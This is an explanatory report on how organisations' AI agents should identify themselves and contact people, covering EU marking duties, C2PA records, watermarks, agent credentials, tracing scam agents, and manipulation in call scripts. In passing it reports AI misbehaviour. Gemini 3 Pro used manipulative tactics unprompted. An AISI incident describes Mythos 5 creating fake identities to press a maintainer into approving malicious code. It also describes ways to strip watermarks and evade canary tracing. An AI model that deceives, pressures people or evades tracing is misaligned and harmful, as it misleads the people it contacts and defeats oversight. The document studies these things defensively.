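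If the woman asks whether she is talking to an AI, even indirectly, the agent should tell her. People who ask "Are you married?" or "Where are you sitting?" often want to know whether they are talking to a person, and a good reply is "I'm an AI, so no." Fewer than a third of people ask directly, so an agent that recognises only "Are you an AI?" will mislead many of the others. The institute has published 1,956 of the typed questions, including 573 direct ones, and a clinic can require its supplier to test them on the agent it will use, with its full instructions. The clinic should read those instructions itself and delete any line that tells the agent to stay in character.

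The Commission suggests a label at the top of an email that an AI agent sends. An RCS chat can carry the same label in its first message. Marks in the content that only software can read don't satisfy the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

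## Marking AI-made content and identifying the agent that sends it

A spoken notice tells someone during a phone call that they are dealing with an AI. A mark that only software can read stays in a recording or text, so someone who gets a forwarded copy can still find out that AI made it, and sometimes who sent it. An agent credential shows which organisation the AI agent acts for and what it may do.

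### The duty to mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce. Software must be able to read the marks, and providers must give people a way to check for them. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), so even a speech tool that an EU clinic has used for years must now mark the voice messages it makes.

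European Commission guidelines (2026) let a company that builds an AI agent rely on the marks that its underlying speech model adds, though the company remains responsible for them. The duty to mark content doesn't cover very short outputs, such as single words, or messages that pass only between machines.

A clinic that clones a real doctor's voice for its recorded messages must audibly tell listeners that AI made them, because the recordings are deepfakes. A hidden mark is not enough, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

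The act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but doesn't specify how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it promise to put a signed record in the file's metadata, which is data stored alongside the content, to hide a watermark in the content itself, and to provide a free detection tool. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says that no technique yet meets all four requirements, and that only one existing technology, C2PA, fits the code's description of the signed record.

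### One voice message under C2PA

C2PA is short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, and people use the same name for its standard. Suppose the clinic's AI supplier makes a 20-second recording that tells the woman her kit is in the post, and sends her the audio file in a messaging app. The speech software attaches a record to the file in four steps:

1. It writes down statements about the recording's origin, such as that AI generated it, which software did so, and when.
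2. It calculates a hash of the audio, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed the sound.
3. It lists the statements and the hash in a single document, which C2PA calls the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate that says whose key it is.

An app that opens the file recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. The C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describes the record as "tamper-evident", which means that anyone can change the recording, but the hash will then no longer match.

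Checkers need the trust list because a scammer can make his own certificate in the name "Riverside Clinic" and produce a mathematically valid signature with it. A free checking program documented in Docs.rs' *c2patool 0.26.68* prints whatever record it finds in a file, but the user sets up trust in known certificates with a separate command. Someone who skips that command could mistake the scammer's certificate for the clinic's.

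| What happened to the recording | Hash matches? | Signature valid? | Signer on the trust list? | What an app can tell the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier sent it and nobody changed it | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI made it, with this software |
| Somebody cut out a sentence | No | Yes | Yes | The audio has changed since the software signed it |
| A scammer signed his own recording with a homemade certificate | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing reliable about who signed it |
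| A messaging app removed the record | No record | No record | No record | Nothing |

Even in the best case, the signature belongs to the speech software, not the clinic. *Identity Assertion*, a companion specification from Creator Assertions, lets a named person or organisation add its own signature to the record. The clinic's signature would generally mean that it authorised the message or helped make it. An app could then show "Made with AI, approved by Riverside Clinic", which is the most a content mark can prove. As with "Stripe, Inc", it also matters who checked that the signer is the Riverside Clinic the woman has in mind.

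She will see this information only if her messaging app reads and displays the record. The record may not reach her, because metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file, according to the law site Mondaq. A voicemail never has a record, because the phone company's system stores only the sound of the call. If the record survives, it stays attached when she forwards the message, so it shouldn't mention her name or her screening. The code encourages signatories to add further detail about a file's origin but leave out private information.

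### How an audio watermark works

A watermark is a pattern in the sound itself, so it stays with the recording when the metadata is lost. One neural network, the embedder, changes the audio slightly to encode a hidden message, and another, the detector, recovers it. Developers usually train the two together and damage the audio before it reaches the detector, for example by filtering or compressing it, so that the embedder learns patterns that survive. *MelShield* (2026) describes a trade-off among sound quality, robustness, security and the amount of information the mark can carry.

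*Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) shows what robustness can cost. Its method is better than earlier ones at surviving when an AI model rebuilds the speech. But it scored 3.03 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality on which higher is better, while AudioSeal, an earlier method, scored 4.37. The ratio of the speech to the change that the watermark made was 12.16 decibels for the new method and 27.60 for AudioSeal. In terms of power:

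10^(12.16 ÷ 10) ≈ 16 and 10^(27.60 ÷ 10) ≈ 575

So the speech had about 16 times the power of the new method's changes, but 575 times the power of AudioSeal's.

A watermark detector gives a probability, not a certain answer. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports the probability that unmarked audio would look as marked as the test clips by chance. With a baseline watermarking method, that probability averaged 3.4% for speech from one AI model, CosyVoice3, which would fail a 1% threshold. With the same method on another model, Spark-TTS, it was about two in a billion. The paper's own method passed easily on both. A clinic should therefore ask its supplier for detection results from the speech model it uses, because a supplier could say "we watermark our audio" in either baseline case.

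### Marks in short emails

Text is harder to mark than sound. A common method has the language model slightly favour a secretly chosen half of the vocabulary as it writes. A detector that knows the secret counts how many words come from that half:

z = (favoured words − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of words, and an unmarked text would score above about 2.3 only 1% of the time. If 60% of the words in a marked text come from the favoured half, a 500-word letter has 300 such words and scores 4.5, which is clear evidence of the mark. A 50-word email has 30 and scores only 1.4, so the detector would miss it.

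Most outreach messages are short, and Chan (2025) notes in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* that the requests AI agents send to websites are too. Companies are marking text anyway. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark the writing of its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

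### Compression, phone lines and re-recording

*Ultrasound Watermark* (November 2026) tested an audio watermark against the kinds of damage that happen during calls. It measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector gives a marked clip a higher score than an unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The watermark remained detectable after common distortions and in the higher-quality formats for internet calls. Aggressive filtering that kept only a middle band of frequencies cut the AUC to 0.76, and filtering out the low frequencies cut it to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Heavy compression also weakened the mark substantially.

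An ordinary phone line filters sound in a similar way. It traditionally samples the voice 8,000 times a second, and sampling captures only frequencies up to half that rate, so everything above 4,000 hertz is lost. According to *CallShield*, some earlier watermarks are designed for 44,100 samples a second and a full second of audio. CallShield's own watermark works at 8,000 samples a second and on very short pieces of sound, but it carries codes between two people whose phones already share a secret, so it wouldn't help a clinic calling someone for the first time.

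Newer compression formats may damage watermarks more than phone lines do. Neural codecs compress speech into a compact description, and an AI model rebuilds it at the other end. The result sounds the same to a listener, but the watermark may be gone. An app could therefore erase a clinic's watermark by switching to a better compression format. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that a watermark's survival depends heavily on which codecs the developers used in training. Training with two very efficient codecs, Mimi and SNAC, gave promising results on codecs not used in training.

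Playing a message through a loudspeaker and recording it on another phone adds echo and background noise to the copy. MelShield lists both among the ordinary changes a watermark should survive, but there seem to be few published results for messages actually re-recorded this way.

### Why a missing mark shows nothing

A valid record with the clinic's own signature is strong evidence that the clinic approved the message. A watermark alone is much weaker evidence, because a clinic and a scammer may use the same speech tool, and their recordings may then carry the same mark. MelShield is designed to give each user of a tool a different mark, but the woman couldn't use the marks to tell the two recordings apart because she wouldn't know which mark belongs to which customer.

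A missing mark is not evidence of fraud or of honesty. The AI Act's marking duty covers free, open-source systems, but a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer can skip the step that adds the mark. A human scammer has no AI output to mark, and neither does a real receptionist who records a message herself. If apps taught people to distrust unmarked audio, people would distrust her message too. A mark can also mislead. Chan warns that an attacker could mark a genuine human recording as AI-made to undermine trust in it.

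Checking for marks from many companies creates another problem. Suppose an app runs the detectors of 20 AI companies, each of which wrongly flags 1% of unmarked recordings, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one flags the receptionist's message is:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Companies that sign the code have promised a shared solution by 2 February 2027. It could be a standard way to send a recording to the right detector, or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. Either should reduce the number of detectors an app has to run.

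### Why a live call is hardest

C2PA's hash needs a finished recording, but an agent on a call generates its replies as it goes. Software could sign a live conversation in short pieces, but an ordinary phone line has no channel for the signatures. The signature behind caller ID covers the call setup, not what the caller says.

The remaining option is the watermark, which the phone line damages. The woman's phone would also have to analyse the audio during the call and find the right detector within seconds. Gausen and colleagues concluded that provenance tools can't provide reliable verification in real time. Even if all this worked, she would learn only that the caller is an AI, which an honest agent would already have told her.

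The law may not require a watermark on an AI agent's voice during phone conversations, because the Commission's guidelines make special exceptions for some ephemeral content that an AI system produces in real time. Even if these exceptions apply, the company that provides the agent still has to make it say that it is an AI. A clinic that leaves recorded messages shouldn't rely on the exceptions, because recordings can be kept and replayed.

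### What goes into an agent credential

Chan argues that as AI content becomes common, knowing that AI made something will do little to help people decide whether to trust it, and knowing whose AI made it will help more. An agent credential identifies whose AI it is in a form that software can check. Engineers are building several parts of such credentials separately.

When an agent fills in a form on a website, the organisation that runs the agent can sign each web request with a private key and publish the matching public key on its own domain. The site can then tell the organisation's agent from a program that merely uses the organisation's name. By November 2025, a draft internet standard for this, Web Bot Auth, had some support, including a preview in Amazon's cloud service.

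A signed description can identify an agent before it acts. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google launched in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, each agent publishes a file called an agent card. The card lists who provides the agent, what it can do and where to reach it, and the provider can sign the file.

Delegated authorisation determines what the agent is allowed to do. Under OAuth, the standard that lets people connect one app to another without sharing a password, an app receives a token that allows only certain actions. The clinic could use the same method to let an agent book appointments but not read test results.

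A registry is a public list that a recipient's software can use to find out which organisation is responsible for an agent and whether it has withdrawn the agent's permission. It works like the registers of text sender names in Ireland and Australia, and raises the same question of who decides what goes on the list. Chan left open who should vouch for the keys that sign AI outputs. The Commission suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store official statements about an agent's identity and powers. It also suggests a version for businesses, which was still a proposal in July 2026.

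The law does little to speed up these standards. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 don't require companies to label their agents' web requests as coming from an AI, because people don't see the requests. Chan argued in 2025 that the article probably did require this. The guidelines require agents to disclose whom they act for, but call for verifiable proof only as far as it is feasible. So the lack of a credential on a request doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

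### An AI agent emails a small business

Suppose the clinic's agent emails a printing firm with four employees. It wants 2,000 leaflets about screening kits and attaches a credential. The firm's software, which would have to be more advanced than most small firms are likely to own today, could check six things:

1. **The domain.** The email passes DMARC, so it came from a server that may send mail for riverside.example.
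2. **The signature.** The software gets the clinic's public key from riverside.example and confirms that the clinic signed the credential.
3. **The holder.** The credential names the agent's own key, and the agent has used that key to sign this email. Otherwise, anyone who had received an earlier email could copy the credential into his own.
4. **The dates.** The credential hasn't expired, and the clinic hasn't withdrawn it.
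5. **The limits.** The credential lets the agent order printing for up to £500. An order for £430 is fine, but the software would flag a request for the printer to pay a "supplier registration fee".
6. **The organisation.** A registry, or a certificate from a body that has checked the clinic's records, connects riverside.example to a real clinic at a known address.

A scammer who owns riverside-clinic.example could pass the first five checks, because he would sign his own credential and set its limits himself, including permission to collect fees. Only the sixth check, or a printer who knows the clinic's real domain, would stop him.

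The limits address a different danger, that an honest clinic's agent could misread its instructions or obey a hidden command on a web page. If the printer's software enforces the limits, such a mistake can cost the clinic no more than £500 per order. The clinic should also cap the total.

The credential also can't show that the clinic will pay its bill. But if there is a dispute, it gives the printer evidence of who placed the order, which an email from "Riverside Clinic" wouldn't.

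### Tracing an agent that has no credential

Most criminals won't attach an honest credential, so tracing their agents requires another method. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that works without the agent's cooperation. It relies on many agents running on a language model hosted by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The victim of a scam agent sees what it does but not whose account it runs on, while the model company has records of the account but doesn't know which of its many conversations is the scam. Chocron and colleagues point to the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face had contained the attack and OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests, but nobody knew the two were connected until the investigations came together.

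If a scam agent were phoning patients in the clinic's name, the method would work like this:

1. The police, or another authorised body, get into a conversation with the agent and say something distinctive. Chocron and colleagues call this a canary.
2. They note the exact time.
3. They ask the model companies to search their records around that time for the canary.
4. A company that finds it can warn or suspend the account holder, or give the police the holder's details through the proper legal process.

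The simplest canary is a made-up reference code. In the tests, the search found every code that the researchers put into a conversation. But speech recognition can mishear a code, and a careful criminal can have software reword everything before it reaches the model.

The researchers therefore also tested canaries made from meaning and style, such as the caller's mood. A single trait like this is far too common to identify a conversation, so they chose 30 traits and planted a random five in each conversation, which gives 142,506 possible combinations. A detector looked for conversations with at least three of the planted five, or at least four for web-browsing and hacking agents.

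| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web browsing | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 conversations are under way at the time, a 1.5% error rate produces about 150 false matches alongside the real one. With nine planted traits and a threshold of six, the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the detector then found only 79% of the marked conversations. Because of these errors, Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list of candidates for people to review. Treating it as proof against any one customer would be a serious misuse.

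The results came from favourable conditions. An AI model wrote all 200,000 test conversations as text chats, so the method is untested on phone calls. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The detector found far fewer marked conversations when an operator knew the full list of traits and rewrote incoming messages to hide them, although in a related test the rewriting also lost information the agent would need.

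The method can't trace an agent that runs on the criminal's own computers. It also needs the model company to keep records and cooperate, and it needs investigators to reach the agent. Reaching it is easy if it answers incoming calls, but if it only makes outgoing calls, investigators have to guess whom it will call next. Even when the method works, it helps only after the first victims have reported the calls.

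It could still add to existing ways of tracing calls. Phone records led investigators from the fake Biden calls to the consultant who had ordered them. A scammer who buys phone lines through shell companies may be harder to trace that way, but his account with the AI provider could give investigators another way to find him.

### Privacy, anonymity and small senders

A method that finds a scammer's account would also find the account of someone who runs an anonymous agent to criticise a government. Chocron and colleagues want companies to accept requests only from authorised bodies, to log every request for audit, and to search their own records without showing other customers' conversations to the requester. These safeguards could fail if a government that wants to silence a critic also controls the authorised bodies. One advantage over a universal credential is that ordinary users don't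 have to identify themselves in advance.

Credentials create a different privacy risk. If an agent signs every web request with the same key, websites could combine their records to track its owner from one site to the next. Chan suggests a compromise in which each request names the AI company and carries a pseudonymous tag for the user. If a website detects abuse, it can report the tag to the company, which can act against the user without revealing their identity to the site.

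The case for requiring proof of identity is strongest for organisations that ask people for money, personal data or a decision about their health. A clinic that asks a stranger for her address, for example, has no good claim to anonymity. The case is much weaker for a private person whose AI assistant asks a restaurant for a table, and weakest for someone who only wants to express an opinion. Rules that treat all AI agents alike would either let organisations stay anonymous or force individuals to give their names even when they have good reasons not to.

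Small senders could be shut out even if the law doesn't require labels. Chan expects that people, or the assistants on their phones, may start refusing calls that lack a label from a known contact, and sees this as a way to make labels work. But a volunteer group that helps people claim benefits isn't a known contact for most of the people it wants to reach. It may also have nobody to handle the paperwork, a problem the Dublin sailing club had when it tried to register a name for its texts.

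Chan's model for solving this is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that helped make encrypted connections normal by giving websites free security certificates. The certificates are free because a computer issues them automatically after checking that the applicant controls the domain, without checking who the applicant is. The same method could give every volunteer group a free agent credential, but it would give one to the owner of riverside-clinic.example just as quickly. Checking identities properly costs money, and if senders have to pay, the volunteers will struggle more than a criminal who expects to make thousands from one victim.

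Public funding could cover part of that cost. A health service or charity regulator already keeps records of the organisations it oversees, and could issue them credentials for free. Software could then show "a regulator has confirmed this organisation", "somebody controls this domain" or "no credential", without labelling either of the last two as fraud. The volunteer group would start with less trust than the hospital, as it does now, but its messages would still be delivered.

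## Wording and conducting the contact without pressure

A credential can show that an AI agent works for Riverside Clinic, but it doesn't control how the agent talks to people. The agent could tell the woman that cancer won't wait and say it can only hold her kit until five o'clock. It would then sound like a scammer, and she would be sensible to hang up even though the call is genuine.

### Where persuasion ends

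Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them, but they disagree about what defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts that treat it as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A clinic would do this if it timed a call for the week after a patient's friend died of cancer. Nagging isn't covert, so this definition leaves it out. Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out nagging, though it covers false deadlines and fear that the facts don't justify. Defining it as pressure includes nagging. The encyclopedia gives an example of pressure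 from a 1986 book on informed consent, in which a patient agrees to take a drug he isn't convinced about because his doctor will be upset if he refuses.

Some philosophers doubt that any one definition can fit all these cases. A clinic can manage without one by asking a question from each account about every line in its script:

- Is the line true, and does it give the facts their proper weight?
- Would it still work if the agent explained why it was there?
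- Can the patient say no without paying for it in guilt, embarrassment or effort?

Persuasion passes all three tests, and a line that fails any of them is manipulative enough to cut. This standard is stricter than European law. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A call that made a patient feel guilty would probably be legal.

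### Deadlines, doctors and small talk

A false deadline is dishonest. Real deadlines are harder to handle, because a bank may have only minutes to stop a suspicious payment. But the bank can quickly hold the payment itself and let the customer call back that evening, so the customer doesn't have to rush.

A clinic may say who it is, and patients may reasonably give that some weight. But it misuses its authority when it relies on the doctor's standing instead of giving reasons, as in "Dr Shah really wants you to do this." If Dr Shah has never discussed the patient, the AI agent has also made up his opinion.

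Frightening facts can be honest. According to the encyclopedia, graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative. But an agent manipulates people if it dwells on dying of bowel cancer and leaves out that most people who take the test get a normal result, even if every sentence is true. Clinics have to choose how to present the facts, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. It is still unfair to pick whichever version gets more people to agree, and the clinic can give both numbers instead.

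A polite, warm voice is ordinary good manners, but flattery and feigned friendship go further. An AI agent that tells a patient "I've been worried about you" claims a feeling and a relationship it doesn't have, and makes refusing seem unkind.

The agent should use only the data it needs to do its job. Private data is the most tempting tool for seeming familiar, because the clinic knows when the woman last came in and which doctor she saw. But mentioning these details works only until she considers how easily a stranger could have got them, and it teaches her to trust the next caller who has bought her records.

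### Giving up tools that work

In the earlier invented example, a warmer text with a deadline raised the response to the clinic by four points and the response to a scammer's copy by five. Pressure also makes it harder to tell honest callers from dishonest ones, and people already tend to misjudge genuine messages that have typical signs of a scam.

Honest callers are easier to recognise when they don't set deadlines. Suppose again that 10 of 100 callers who claim to be from the clinic are genuine, and that 80% of the fake callers set a deadline. If no genuine caller does, a call without a deadline has a 36% chance of being genuine (10 in 28). If half of the genuine callers set deadlines too, that chance falls to 22% (5 in 23).

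Scammers could drop the deadline too, but that would be harder for them than copying a logo, because most phone scams have to succeed before the victim calls her bank or her daughter. A clinic loses little if a patient takes a week to decide, so allowing that time comes close to meeting Spence's rule that a useful signal must be easier for the honest sender to give. The signal doesn't work against scammers who can wait, and some wait for months.

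Pressure is also a moral problem, because medical ethicists widely hold that consent obtained by manipulation isn't valid, even if the treatment does the patient good. One objection is that a guilt trip might get someone tested who would otherwise die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that manipulation always counts against an action but that other reasons can outweigh it, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

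The clinic has less justification for pressure than the interrogator, because it can write, offer a conversation with a nurse, or ask again next year. It also can't know which patients the test will help. Screening misses some cancers and sends some healthy people for examinations that carry risks. A patient who understands this can reasonably say no.

### What persuasive AI does without being told

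Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants exchanged messages with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it a side to argue for and told it not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that favoured one side.

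The AI was best at changing minds on investments and worst on health. In the health experiments, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way. The model with those instructions persuaded more people to switch sides than either the cards or the other model. So pressure can work on health decisions, at least on a choice between two invented supplements, and a clinic that avoids it may lose some acceptances.

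In the policy conversations, people's beliefs and behaviour changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear with people who were already resisting it.

An AI agent that argues well and never tires could wear a patient down using only true statements. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), which found that AI's political arguments were persuasive mostly because they were rich in facts, and that tailoring them to the individual added little. They also cite work by Schoenegger and colleagues (2026), in which AI persuaded people better than humans who were paid for succeeding. The agent should therefore explain the offer once, answer the patient's questions and stop.

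Even without instructions to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro used at least one manipulative tactic in 8.8% of its replies on public policy, compared with 30.3% when the researchers asked for them. If an agent made ten replies in a call at that rate, and each was independent, the chance of at least one such tactic would be:

1 − 0.912^10 ≈ 60%

The true figure is probably lower, since the tactics may cluster in certain conversations, and a clinic's agent wouldn't be arguing about politics. Still, an instruction like "persuade patients to accept a kit" is risky. An instruction like "tell patients about the offer and record their answer" gives the agent no reason to pressure them.

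The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the most extreme example in its *Incident Report*. During a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake online identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

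### A week of friendly messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* shows that a friendly relationship is weak evidence that a contact can be trusted. The researchers enrolled 32 people, mostly from a university community, in what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Ten dropped out, leaving 22. For seven days, each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent instructed to hide that it was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

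| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Share of the participants' messages | 70–80% | 20–30% |

Participants also scored the AI higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004). They rated it only slightly more reliable, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.076). So they felt closer to the AI without clearly thinking it more dependable, and many did what it asked.

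About ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Every participant got both requests, so the strength of this result depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, it would do so about 18% of the time. The apps also differed, since the human's was a puzzle game and the AI's was a productivity tool. The human partners had six hours of training, far less than a professional scammer gets.

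Scammers can build rapport, whether or not AI is better at it. The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, many of them trafficked there. One described lessons in giving targets "emotional value". The researchers asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

Software doesn't reliably spot this friendliness either. The researchers had an AI write 250 conversations for each of several types of scam and ran them through Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta. It flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which used urgent and threatening language, but only 2% of the romance scams, and every one of those flags was for something innocent. Filters like this may therefore flag a genuine clinic that writes urgently and miss a patient scammer.

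### Exposing the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist manipulation better when they can see it. Online, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic they had chosen, such as managing money, while the AI secretly steered them towards a harmful choice. After the AI's third message, 238 of them began to see labels on manipulative replies. They could open a reply to see the manipulative wording, the tactic and the hidden aim.

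People with the labels moved 3.3 points towards the AI's view on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without them. Those with the labels also trusted the AI's intentions less, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0.

Every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so the study can't show whether the labels helped people tell good advisers from bad ones or made them warier of all advisers. A second group talking to an honest AI, with some false alarms among the labels, would have distinguished these two effects.

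The labels also came from the AI itself, which recorded the tactic it planned to use before writing each reply. The researchers had tried to detect tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately on what counted as manipulation, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. Scammers won't share their agents' plans, so this tool is far from able to protect people on real calls.

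A clinic can read its own agent's plans, though, by having the agent log why it chose each reply. Staff can then read a sample of the logs beside the transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues' list of tactics is a useful checklist: guilt, fear, maligning others, making people doubt their surroundings or their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The classifier did poorly, so staff shouldn't leave this review to another AI.

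### Choices to make before the first call

The NCSC has published advice on wording texts and calls, and CCMA, a British contact-centre body, issued a guide to outbound calls in 2025. Hiya, which sells call protection, supported the CCMA guide and supplied its figures, so the guide's advice to consider showing a brand name on calls deserves some caution. Much of the other advice is sensible and costs little. The two guides and the evidence above suggest an order for a clinic's decisions.

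1. Decide whether to make contact at all. CCMA recommends calling people who have shown a genuine interest in the service. Screening outreach can't follow that literally, because it exists for people who haven't responded. The clinic should at least check that day's records, since a call about a test that the patient had last month looks like a scam. If a letter would do, it should send a letter.
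2. Ask for consent early. The registration form can ask whether the clinic's AI may phone, and the answer should be easy to change.
3. Settle on the numbers and names. The NCSC advises organisations to use as few as possible, keep them the same, and publish them. It also warns against vague sender names such as "Alert".
4. Leave links out of texts. If one is unavoidable, the NCSC wants it short and readable, such as gov.uk/coronavirus.
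5. Ask for nothing secret, and tell patients in advance what the clinic will never ask for.
6. Give people time. The NCSC tells organisations to avoid language that causes panic or implies urgency.
7. Make refusal easy. CCMA counts silence and hanging up as unspoken requests to stop. But a patient may hang up in order to check the call, as the clinic has told her to. The clinic should stop calling her and keep the offer open by letter.
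8. Provide a person on request. Neither guide covers this, but the agent should transfer the call the first time a patient asks, without making her explain why.

CCMA also recommends saying early who is calling and why, and avoiding silences at the start, which make a call seem robotic. Slow software can cause the same pause when an AI agent calls.

### One invitation, from letter to follow-up

The woman's clinic wants to offer her a bowel cancer screening test. It starts with a letter, which can carry the details about her health that a caller shouldn't mention until he knows who has answered. A letter also costs a scammer postage for each person, though that won't stop all of them. The main text might read:

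> Our records show no bowel cancer screening test for you in the past two years, so we would like to offer you one. You do it at home and post it back. It can find cancer early, when it is easier to treat. It misses some cancers, and some people without cancer get a result that leads to a hospital examination. The leaflet gives the numbers. It is your choice whether to have the test. If we have not heard from you by 14 January, our AI assistant may ring you on a weekday between 10am and 5pm, from 01632 960111. It will give you the code 4729. It will never ask for your date of birth, your address, a password or money. If a caller asks for any of these, or does not know the code, please hang up and ring us on 01632 960100, the number on all our letters. You can also ring that number or return the slip below to say yes or no, ask a question, or cancel the call.

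The woman, here called Mrs Hall, doesn't reply, so the agent rings on 18 January. The table gives two versions of the call, both from the real clinic.

| Moment | Call with pressure | Call without pressure | What the line without pressure relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Hi Margaret, it's Ana! How's your day going?" | "Hello, this is Riverside Clinic's AI assistant. I have a message for Mrs Hall about a letter we posted." | Disclosure, for the fact that it is an AI; an authenticated number, for the clinic's name |
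| Showing who is calling | "You saw Dr Shah in March, so you know it's really us." | "The code on your letter is 4729." | A code agreed in advance |
| Offering a check | "There's no need to ring back, the lines are very busy." | "Please don't give me any personal details. You can hang up and ring the number on any of our letters." | The independent check, but only if she makes it |
| Making the offer | "You're overdue for a test that could save your life." | "Would you like us to send what the letter describes?" | The letter, which has already given the reasons |
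| Delivery | "Just confirm your address and date of birth." | "It will go to the address we already have." | A limited request, which leaves an impostor nothing to collect |
| Time | "I can only hold this kit until five." | "You don't have to decide today." | No proof: it is a promise that she can confirm with reception |
| Refusal | "Most women your age say yes. Can I ask what's worrying you?" | "That's fine. We won't ring you about this again." | No proof: the clinic has to keep its word |
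| Asking for a person | "I can help with everything you need!" | "I'll put you through to a member of staff now." | No proof: a scammer can transfer a call too, so she can still ring reception |

A scammer could copy the entire call with pressure and get the woman's address and date of birth. If he copied the call without pressure, he would have to guess the code or leave it out, and the Nigerian trial suggests that she might not notice if he left it out. Even then, he would have to ask for her address or date of birth, which the letter told her the clinic never asks for.

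The script also needs to cover calls that don't go as planned. If her husband picks up, the agent says it has a message for Mrs Hall, without saying what the letter was about. If she asks whether the test hurts, the agent answers from the leaflet. If she mentions bleeding or other symptoms, it stops the script and transfers her to a member of staff, because a screening kit is the wrong response to symptoms. A voicemail should give the same opening notice and then only refer her to the letter.

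What happens next depends on her answer:

- If she says yes, the clinic posts the kit and sends a text from its registered name: "We have posted the item you asked for. If you didn't ask for it, please ring the number on our letters." The text has no link, and it will alert her if somebody else accepted in her name.
- If she says no, the clinic records it and doesn't ask again until the next screening round.
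- If she hangs up, the clinic sends one more letter and makes no more calls.
- If nobody answers, the agent tries once more at a different time of day, and then the clinic writes.

The letter that comes with the kit should explain how the result will arrive. A scammer who has learned that she accepted a kit could ring a fortnight later with "abnormal results" and a bill for an urgent appointment. The letter can say that results come by post, that staff will phone if she needs an examination, and that nobody will ask for payment over the phone.

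The clinic should compare scripts by how many people return the kit. Suppose that, per 100 patients, a call with pressure gets 30 acceptances and 12 returned kits, while a call without it gets 24 acceptances and 14 returned kits. Counting acceptances would favour the call with pressure, although fewer people would have taken the test. The clinic should also compare complaints and requests to stop calling, since each may mean a patient who won't pick up next time.

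## Warning the public about scams without teaching them to refuse real help

Even if Riverside Clinic writes a careful letter and an unhurried call script, Mrs Hall could still refuse the call, because a poster at her bank may have taught her to hang up on any call like it. Banks, regulators and police forces often warn the public with a short list of scam markers, or warning signs.

### What common tips did in Kenya

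Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, tested a list of this kind in Kenya, where mobile money and phone fraud are both part of daily life. They gathered real scam texts and real official messages from Twitter and a Kenyan anti-fraud Facebook group, and kept the ones their coders found hard to classify. In an online survey, they asked 1,000 people to sort 12 of these messages, eight scams and four genuine messages from banks and phone companies.

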